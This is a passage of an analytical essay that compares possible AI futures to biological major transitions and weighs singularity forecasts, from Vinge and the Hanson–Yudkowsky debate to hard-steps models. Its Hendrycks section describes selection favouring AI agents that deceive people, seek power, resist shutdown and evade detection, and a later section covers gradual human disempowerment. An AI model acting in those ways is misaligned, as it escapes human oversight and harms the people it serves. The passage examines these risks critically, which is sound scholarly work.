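The parts of such a unit lose much of their independence. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the larger unit's control over the information its parts receive, which lets it direct their behaviour faster than natural selection could. Simple parts are easier to control, even though intelligent ones may be more useful. This could help explain the simplification that McShea described in mitochondria, and some castes of social insects also have smaller brains. Parts that keep too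 much independence can threaten the whole, as cancer cells do in a body. Brains also tend to shrink in social mammals as group members become more closely related and divide up the work.

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues treat human culture as an exception so far. Language lets groups adapt quickly, but it has not turned them into super-organisms, because people still belong to overlapping groups, a point McShea also made. Institutions use reputation, punishment and payment to direct people with very different motives, so they don't need simple members. The city-like future that Evans and colleagues describe is much more like this exception than like a body. Its best precedent is therefore language, whose place in the series of major transitions biologists dispute.

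The same paper includes an argument for plurality. A tightly unified collective may stop producing new behaviour because it has to keep its parts under control. If that is also true of AI, a loose society of agents could be more inventive than a single system. But a less inventive system could still dominate if it controlled most of the chips.

Transitions also differ in how far they concentrate control. In a honeybee colony, one queen lays nearly all the eggs, but she does not decide where the workers look for food. That choice emerges from the dances of many foragers reporting their finds. The nucleus controls a complex cell's reproduction and everyday activity far more than a queen controls her colony's. Insect colonies and complex cells are both on Szathmáry's list, so even if AI belonged there too, we could not infer whether one system will end up in charge.

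### Coexistence, subordination and displacement

The history of life offers at least three precedents for what happens to an older form when a new one appears.

| Precedent | What happened to the older form | What it kept | A similar outcome for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence: bacteria beside complex cells | It went on living independently | Its own reproduction and way of life | People live alongside AI and can manage without it |
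| Subordination: mitochondria | It became part of a new individual | An essential task and a few of its genes | People do necessary work in systems that AI regulates |
| Displacement: RNA as the carrier of heredity | It lost this role to DNA | Other work in the cell | AI takes over the work of developing and passing on culture |

Coexistence is the most encouraging of the three. Bacteria have survived alongside complex cells partly because many live in places and on foods that complex cells can't use. People would have less protection if machines needed the same land and energy. Complex hosts without mitochondria may have done much worse than bacteria, since none seems to have left descendants.

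In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey warns that humans could become essential but subordinate parts of a human–AI composite, like mitochondria in the complex cell. The partners that formed that cell did not share control equally. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which holds most of the genes and regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion. Rainey argues that it would make no difference to selection on a human–AI composite which partner had made the other. Control would go to whichever was better at managing information and coordinating reproduction.

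The precedent is less threatening than the warning Rainey bases on it. The host kept control in the complex cell, and in his account people are closer to the host, because AI arises within human society. His case for worrying is instead that AI may soon be better than people at managing information. The warning also applies only if people and AI form such a composite.

Displacement is the least certain precedent, because biologists only infer from the chemistry of living cells that RNA carried heredity before DNA did. If they are right, DNA took over because it is more stable and cells can copy it far more accurately. RNA still carries instructions from genes to the machinery that builds proteins, and some viruses use it for their genomes. A displaced form can therefore survive by doing other work, but RNA survived because cells still needed that work.

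### Selection among many AIs

Like Evans and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety predicts many AIs rather than one. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) reasons that AIs can specialise, work in parallel and make better decisions together than alone. Unlike Evans and colleagues, he doubts that people would remain useful members of the group. Groups of people and AIs might do best at first, but once AIs are better at every mental task, groups made up only of AIs would have the advantage. He compares this to a jury, which may be more accurate than a single expert, but not if it mixes adults with toddlers.

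Hendrycks argues that natural selection will apply to AIs, since they will vary and some will spread more than others. Unlike Rainey, he does not require them to reproduce, so a retrained model that resembles its predecessor is enough. This kind of selection could therefore favour AIs over people even if humans and AI never formed a new individual.

Suppose one company tells its AI agents never to break the law, and a rival tells its agents not to get caught. The rival's agents have more options, so they will sometimes make more money, and other companies will copy them. Hendrycks expects such competition to favour agents that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. He calls these traits selfish because they help an agent spread at others' expense, whether or not it intends to be selfish.

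Animals often cooperate, but Hendrycks thinks the usual reasons would not protect people. Returning favours makes sense only while people have something to offer. Help between relatives depends on how closely related they are. If r is relatedness, b the benefit to the one who receives help and c the cost to the one who gives it, selection favours helping when

r × b > c

For full siblings r is 0.5, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For exact copies r is 1, so the benefit need only exceed the cost. Between people and AIs r is close to zero, and Hendrycks concludes that AIs would favour one another over people. The same rule suggests that a million copies of one model might cooperate as closely as the cells of a body, at least if selection had shaped how they treat one another. Power could then be highly concentrated even in a world with many AIs.

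This argument's weakest point is its assumption about who does the selecting. Farmers bred cattle and dogs to be docile, and people who decide which AIs to copy could also choose the ones that behave well. Hendrycks replies that people can select only for what they see. An AI that merely seems useful, or that has become too inconvenient to remove, will also spread. He accepts that worldwide coordination could restrain the competition, and proposes safeguards including better training objectives and regulation. His argument is strongest where buyers can't check how an AI behaves and rivals can't agree on limits.

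### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without any AI seeking power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well partly because they have needed people to function. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and pay for labour has made up about 60% for more than a century. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out policy. If AI did most of this work, companies and states would have much less reason to look after people, even if nobody meant to harm them.

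Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and an extreme version of this future. In the mild one, people may live well and even grow richer, but they make a shrinking share of the decisions. In the extreme one, they can't afford enough land, energy or food, even though the economy is booming by the usual measures. In the paper's simplified model of automation, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines have taken over every task, so early wage gains could be misleading.

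They compare people in the extreme version to cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by systems that the animals neither understand nor influence. The comparison also shows why evolutionary success is a poor measure of how people would fare. If success means leaving descendants, cattle and mitochondria have both done extremely well. Cattle are abundant while their wild ancestors are extinct, and mitochondria live in almost every complex cell on Earth.

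This future could have many agents, many institutions and no single mind in charge, like the society Evans and colleagues describe. They write that humans will remain "in the loop", but give little reason to think that competition would keep humans there. Their proposed checks and balances might help, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies could weaken such checks by using the profits from replacing workers to influence governments and public opinion. Concentrated power would not necessarily be worse for people. A single authority could stop the competition that drives this process, but it could also rule badly with nobody able to stop it.

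In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out resistance that would slow the process down. People also respond to what they expect. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. In the same way, the expectation of superhuman machines could set off conflict and sudden political change before any such machine exists. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity", a break in the pace of political change that could happen even if AI itself improved steadily.

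The objection is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice the danger and act together, and explain why they might fail. But their reasons do not show that resistance will fail. Unlike the bacteria that became mitochondria, people can organise to resist, by striking, voting and passing laws while companies and governments still depend on them.

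## How much past transitions can tell us about the next

Forecasts of one mind, a society or a replacement all draw on earlier transitions. Vinge thought that people living before the next transition could not foresee what would follow it. If he was right, these forecasts are of little use. Others have tried to forecast the transition from the dates of earlier ones, and the heads of several AI companies now say it has begun.

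### What a lesser mind can foresee

Vinge took some of his evidence from science fiction. Its writers could once set the unimaginable millions of years ahead, but by 1993, he wrote, their careful extrapolations were running into "an opaque wall across the future", and even an interplanetary empire seemed to lie beyond it. He explained the wall by saying that superhuman minds would be to us as we are to animals. This comparison combines three separate claims: that people can't predict what such minds will think, what they will do, or anything about a world that contains them.

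The claim about thoughts is the strongest. A chess player who could predict every move of the world champion could play those moves and would be just as good. So nobody can fully predict the reasoning of a better mind, at least in the areas where it is better. But Vinge distinguished a "weakly superhuman" mind, which is like a human mind that runs much faster, from a "strongly superhuman" one, which is different in kind. People could follow the weakly superhuman mind's reasoning afterwards if they had the time. To illustrate the stronger kind, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of subjective time, would ever arrive at a human insight. People may be better placed than the dog, since they can often check a proof line by line even if they could never have found it.

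The claim about actions only partly follows. The same chess player can't predict the champion's next move but can confidently predict that the champion will win, because everyone knows the champion is trying to win. If people knew a machine's goals, they could often predict the outcome without knowing the steps it would take. If they didn't know its goals, they would have trouble predicting the outcome, but this would also be true of a stupid machine.

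The claim about the world doesn't follow. Superhuman minds would still need energy, and their signals could not travel faster than light. Vinge himself made several guesses about life after the singularity. He expected minds to copy and merge parts of themselves over links far faster than speech, and simpler minds to go on doing routine work inside larger ones. He also thought a mind that lived for thousands of years would have to grow or it would start to repeat itself.

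He even found a precedent for the new era, placing it in a "larger tradition of change and cooperation" that perhaps began before life did. He cited the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that cooperation between species is a great driving force in evolution. All these guesses may be wrong, but he would have had no reason to make them if he believed that nothing could be known.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky in 2008

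Forecasters can take an inside view, reasoning from the details of the case at hand, or an outside view, using the statistics of similar cases. Someone planning a new kitchen can estimate how long it will take by adding up the time for each job or by asking how long the neighbours' kitchens took. Asking the neighbours usually gives a better estimate, because plans leave out most of what will go wrong.

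Robin Hanson wanted to take an outside view of AI, which means forecasting from similar past cases. In the mailing-list post *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2005) argued that no such view exists, because the method needs many similar, nearly independent cases and no past situation is similar enough to the arrival of AI. He added that people tend to choose their analogies after deciding what the answer should be.

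Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in a series of blog posts in late 2008, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson's evidence was the four growth modes he had identified, from animal brains to industry. He thought the world might be overdue for a fifth, and expected the transition to take a few years at most.

Yudkowsky replied that the right method depends on the problem. Engineers could plot the first flight to the Moon because they understood every part precisely. For a problem that resembles many earlier ones, such as remodeling a kitchen, past results are a better guide than a detailed plan. When the underlying causes change, he argued, neither method works, and the best anyone can do is to think through the new causes and draw loose conclusions where the evidence strongly favors one side. He called this the "weak inside view". For example, human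 engineers had improved computer chips at a steady rate for decades. If minds a million times as fast took over the design work, he would expect progress to speed up, although he couldn't say by how much.

Hanson's best reply was that every forecast of something new relies on ideas drawn from something old. In his example, comparing a hammer to a mask because they have similar colours is superficial for someone packing a toolbox but right for someone decorating a wall. A comparison has to suit its purpose, and he thought the economics of growth suited this purpose because thousands of researchers had tested its concepts over decades. Yudkowsky had largely worked out his concepts alone, and nobody had tried them on a wide range of events.

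Hanson's test case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed building computer tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up, even though its work had looked like an ideal start for runaway improvement. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community. Yudkowsky, astonished by the comparison, thought Engelbart had failed where human brains had succeeded largely because too little of what the team produced fed back into its own ability to improve. He regarded this difference as decisive for AI.

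Yudkowsky's strongest argument came from the origin of life, the first transition in the record. For nine billion years, on his account, the universe contained stars and planets but nothing that copied itself. An observer who knew that entire history could not have extrapolated from it to a squirrel. The atoms in the first replicator behaved as atoms always had, so the observer might in principle have predicted what was coming from the behavior of atoms, but no earlier event resembled the replicator as a whole.

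This example also counts against Yudkowsky's own method of thinking through the causes. He admitted that he might not have foreseen birds and squirrels either, and might have expected the replicator to fill its tidal pool and stop. If so, neither method would have predicted what followed the origin of life, and the singularity would not be the first transition whose results neither could predict.

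Both men also misjudged the route to AI, at least so far. Of the two routes they discussed, Hanson thought copies of individual human brains were more likely to come first, and Yudkowsky thought programs written by hand were more likely. The large language models that now lead the field are neither. A forecast from causes depends on identifying the right causes, and we can't do that from a list of dates.

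### How little a short list can bear

Hanson's list is also very short. His four events have three gaps between them, which give only two ratios for judging how fast the series is speeding up. The table shows his list beside five events that scientists often name as necessary steps towards human beings. The geobiologist Daniel Mills and colleagues compiled those five in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*.

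| | Hanson's jumps in growth | Steps towards humans |
|---|---|---|
| Events | Animal brains, humans, farming, industry | Life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, *Homo sapiens* |
| Gaps between them | 598 million, 2 million and 9,800 years | 840 million years on average, none shorter than about 500 million |
| Pattern | Each gap is 200 to 300 times shorter than the last | The gaps are roughly equal |
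| Next event, if the pattern continues | 33 to 48 years after industry | About 840 million years after *Homo sapiens* |

Hanson dated industry to about 200 years before 2008, so extrapolating from the gaps between his transitions puts the next jump in the 1840s or 1850s. Doing the same with the other list puts the next step so far ahead that the Earth may be close to uninhabitable by then. The two waiting times differ by a factor of about 20 million. Hanson himself based his forecast on how much the economy had grown in each growth mode, not on the gaps between transitions.

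Even if Hanson's list is the right one, two ratios are too few to predict the next gap precisely. If their logarithms are random draws from a bell curve, the standard formula gives a 95% range for the next gap of about six months to about 3,000 years. Hanson put the chance that the series would continue roughly as before at between a half and three quarters, which may still be too confident for a pattern based on three gaps.

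Adding one event to the list of past transitions can greatly change the predicted date of the next. A reader of *The Weak Inside View*, one of Yudkowsky's posts in the debate, objected that there had been more than four such shifts, and named multicellular life, sex, the first tools and writing. Adding writing, at about 5,000 years ago, splits Hanson's last gap into two of nearly equal length, and extrapolating from those two would put the next transition around the year 6400. Another reader defended Hanson, saying he had used the best available data on productivity, in which these other shifts are hard to see. That is a fair reply for writing, but a weaker one for sex and multicellular life, which came before his data begin.

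A forecaster can also choose a different kind of list. *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, a post on the website LessWrong, calls this "reference class tennis". One commenter there had put the singularity in the class of beliefs in the coming of a new world, which by his count had never come true. Hanson put it in the class of jumps in growth, which by definition had all happened. The two classes give opposite forecasts, and no statistical rule decides between them.

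Even a short list of past transitions can rule out the claim that growth never jumps. Two jumps would be enough, regardless of when they happened or which other events belong on the list.

### Looking back from a planet that succeeded

The equal gaps in the second list may be a selection effect. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noted that humans appeared when the Earth was about 5 billion years old, while the Sun's normal lifetime is about 10 billion. He thought evolution had no direct connection to how long a star burns, so he found it odd that the two periods agreed to within a factor of two. If intelligent life usually took much less time to evolve, humans should have appeared on a much younger Earth. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, the agreement would be a coincidence. Carter concluded that it usually takes far longer. Most planets would then run out of time, and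 observers would exist only on the few where intelligent life did evolve, which would tend to happen late in the star's life.

This is the hard-steps model. A step is "hard" if its average waiting time is long compared with the time available. If evolution has to complete n equally hard steps, its chance of finishing within a time t grows as

P ∝ tⁿ

Among planets that complete all n hard steps within the total time T, the last step comes on average at T × n/(n + 1). That is halfway through with one hard step, two-thirds of the way with two and four-fifths with four. Carter proposed one or two. Later climate models suggest that the Earth will stay habitable for only another 1 to 1.9 billion years, which would mean that humans arrived 70 to 80% of the way through. That fits about two to four steps.

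The model also predicts equal gaps between steps, even when the steps differ greatly in difficulty. For example, an angler has one hour to fish. She must first catch a rare small fish, which takes ten hours on average, and then use it as bait for a rarer large one, which takes a hundred. She catches both in about one session in 2,000. In those sessions, each catch takes about 20 minutes on average, even though the large fish is ten times as hard to catch, and about 20 minutes are left over. Someone who saw only those sessions would expect her to catch a third, equally rare fish in the next 20 minutes, and would almost always be wrong.

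Hanson proposed that some step between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy is very unlikely, and called it the "Great Filter". Eight of his nine steps are in Earth's past, but he warned that the filter could still lie ahead. Observers could exist only if the earlier steps had succeeded, so those successes are no evidence that the next step will be easy.

Mills and colleagues question whether the hard steps exist. Carter had rejected the idea that intelligent life evolves quickly because he could think of nothing that would have delayed it on Earth. Mills and colleagues propose that the Earth itself caused the delay. The early planet may have been unfit for complex cells, animals and people, and each may have evolved once conditions allowed. On this view, humans did not appear earlier because the Earth became habitable for them only late in its history.

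They also explain why an innovation that appears only once in the history of life may not be as improbable as biologists often assume. Other instances may have died out. Biologists thought plastids had a single origin until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures from a different bacterium, only 90 to 140 million years ago. Three *Paulinella* species with these structures are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If those three had lived and died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that it had happened twice.

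A successful transition can also prevent a repetition. The first living things may have eaten or outcompeted any later beginnings of life, and photosynthesis later added oxygen to the air, which destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had started. Humans may also have prevented a repetition if they drove the Neanderthals to extinction. Mills and colleagues present their explanation as a testable rival to the hard-steps model and do not claim to have disproved that model.

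They call it a category error to use the major transitions as a list of hard steps. The narrow definition of a major transition covers only three of the five events in the table, excluding photosynthesis and *Homo sapiens*. Biologists' lists also include naked mole-rat colonies and the Portuguese man o' war, a floating colony that looks like a jellyfish, although neither had anything to do with human origins. Arranging the major transitions in a sequence from microbes to people, with machines next, leaves out the transitions that led elsewhere.

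The gaps between the steps mostly reflect the limited time Earth stays habitable if Carter was right, or the state of the planet if Mills and colleagues are right. In either case, we can't use the gaps to predict how long computer research will take.

### Living through it

Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (August 2026) collects statements that the singularity is under way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on a podcast in July, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk had been making the same claim since January. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of "standing in the foothills of the singularity", while Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers the term "the AI exponential".

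These men run companies that gain if investors believe them, and they are describing a different event from Vinge's. Axios defines the singularity as the moment when machines begin to speed up their own evolution. That is a change of mechanism, and it could have begun without making the future impossible to foresee. Axios also notes that people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computers, and that daily life could change far more slowly than the laboratories. Altman titled a 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", whereas Vinge expected the old rules to disappear "perhaps in the blink of an eye".

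Agüera y Arcas thinks AI is already general and that later changes are only of degree. He sees a case for dating general AI as far back as the 1940s, when engineers built the first machines that learned to predict sequences. In his view, a network trained only to read handwriting would learn to discuss philosophy if it were large enough and saw enough handwritten philosophy. If narrow tasks can require general intelligence in this way, no point in AI's development stands out as the moment it became general.

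A smooth trend can still lead to an unforeseen result. Someone who had never seen ice could watch water cool by one degree an hour and predict every temperature down to 0°C without guessing that the water would turn solid. Agüera y Arcas seems to accept this, since he asks in the same chapter whether humanity will survive and leaves the question open.

People may be able to describe a transition as they live through it even if nobody could have predicted it, so to test whether prediction has a limit, we need to look at what people predicted beforehand. Factory workers in 1850 could describe the industrial revolution, but few farmers in 1700 had seen it coming. Vinge's comparison of the singularity to a black hole allows for this too. Nobody outside can see past the horizon, but a traveller who falls into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special when crossing the horizon.

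Vinge's essay is a fair test because he wrote it 33 years ago. He expected automation to take over higher and higher levels of work, which describes programming in 2026 rather well. He also thought the decisive step might surprise the researchers, who would protest that they had only been adjusting some parameters. If the singularity has begun, he foresaw a good deal of it, and it is not the opaque wall he described. If it hasn't, we can't infer anything about what lies behind the wall from people's ability to make sense of 2026. His account favours the second reading, since he expected people to talk about the singularity commonly before it happened and thought it might still come as a great surprise.

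The limit on forecasting may also arrive gradually, as forecasts stay useful for shorter and shorter periods. People could then live through the whole change and describe each year as it came, without ever being able to forecast ten years ahead.
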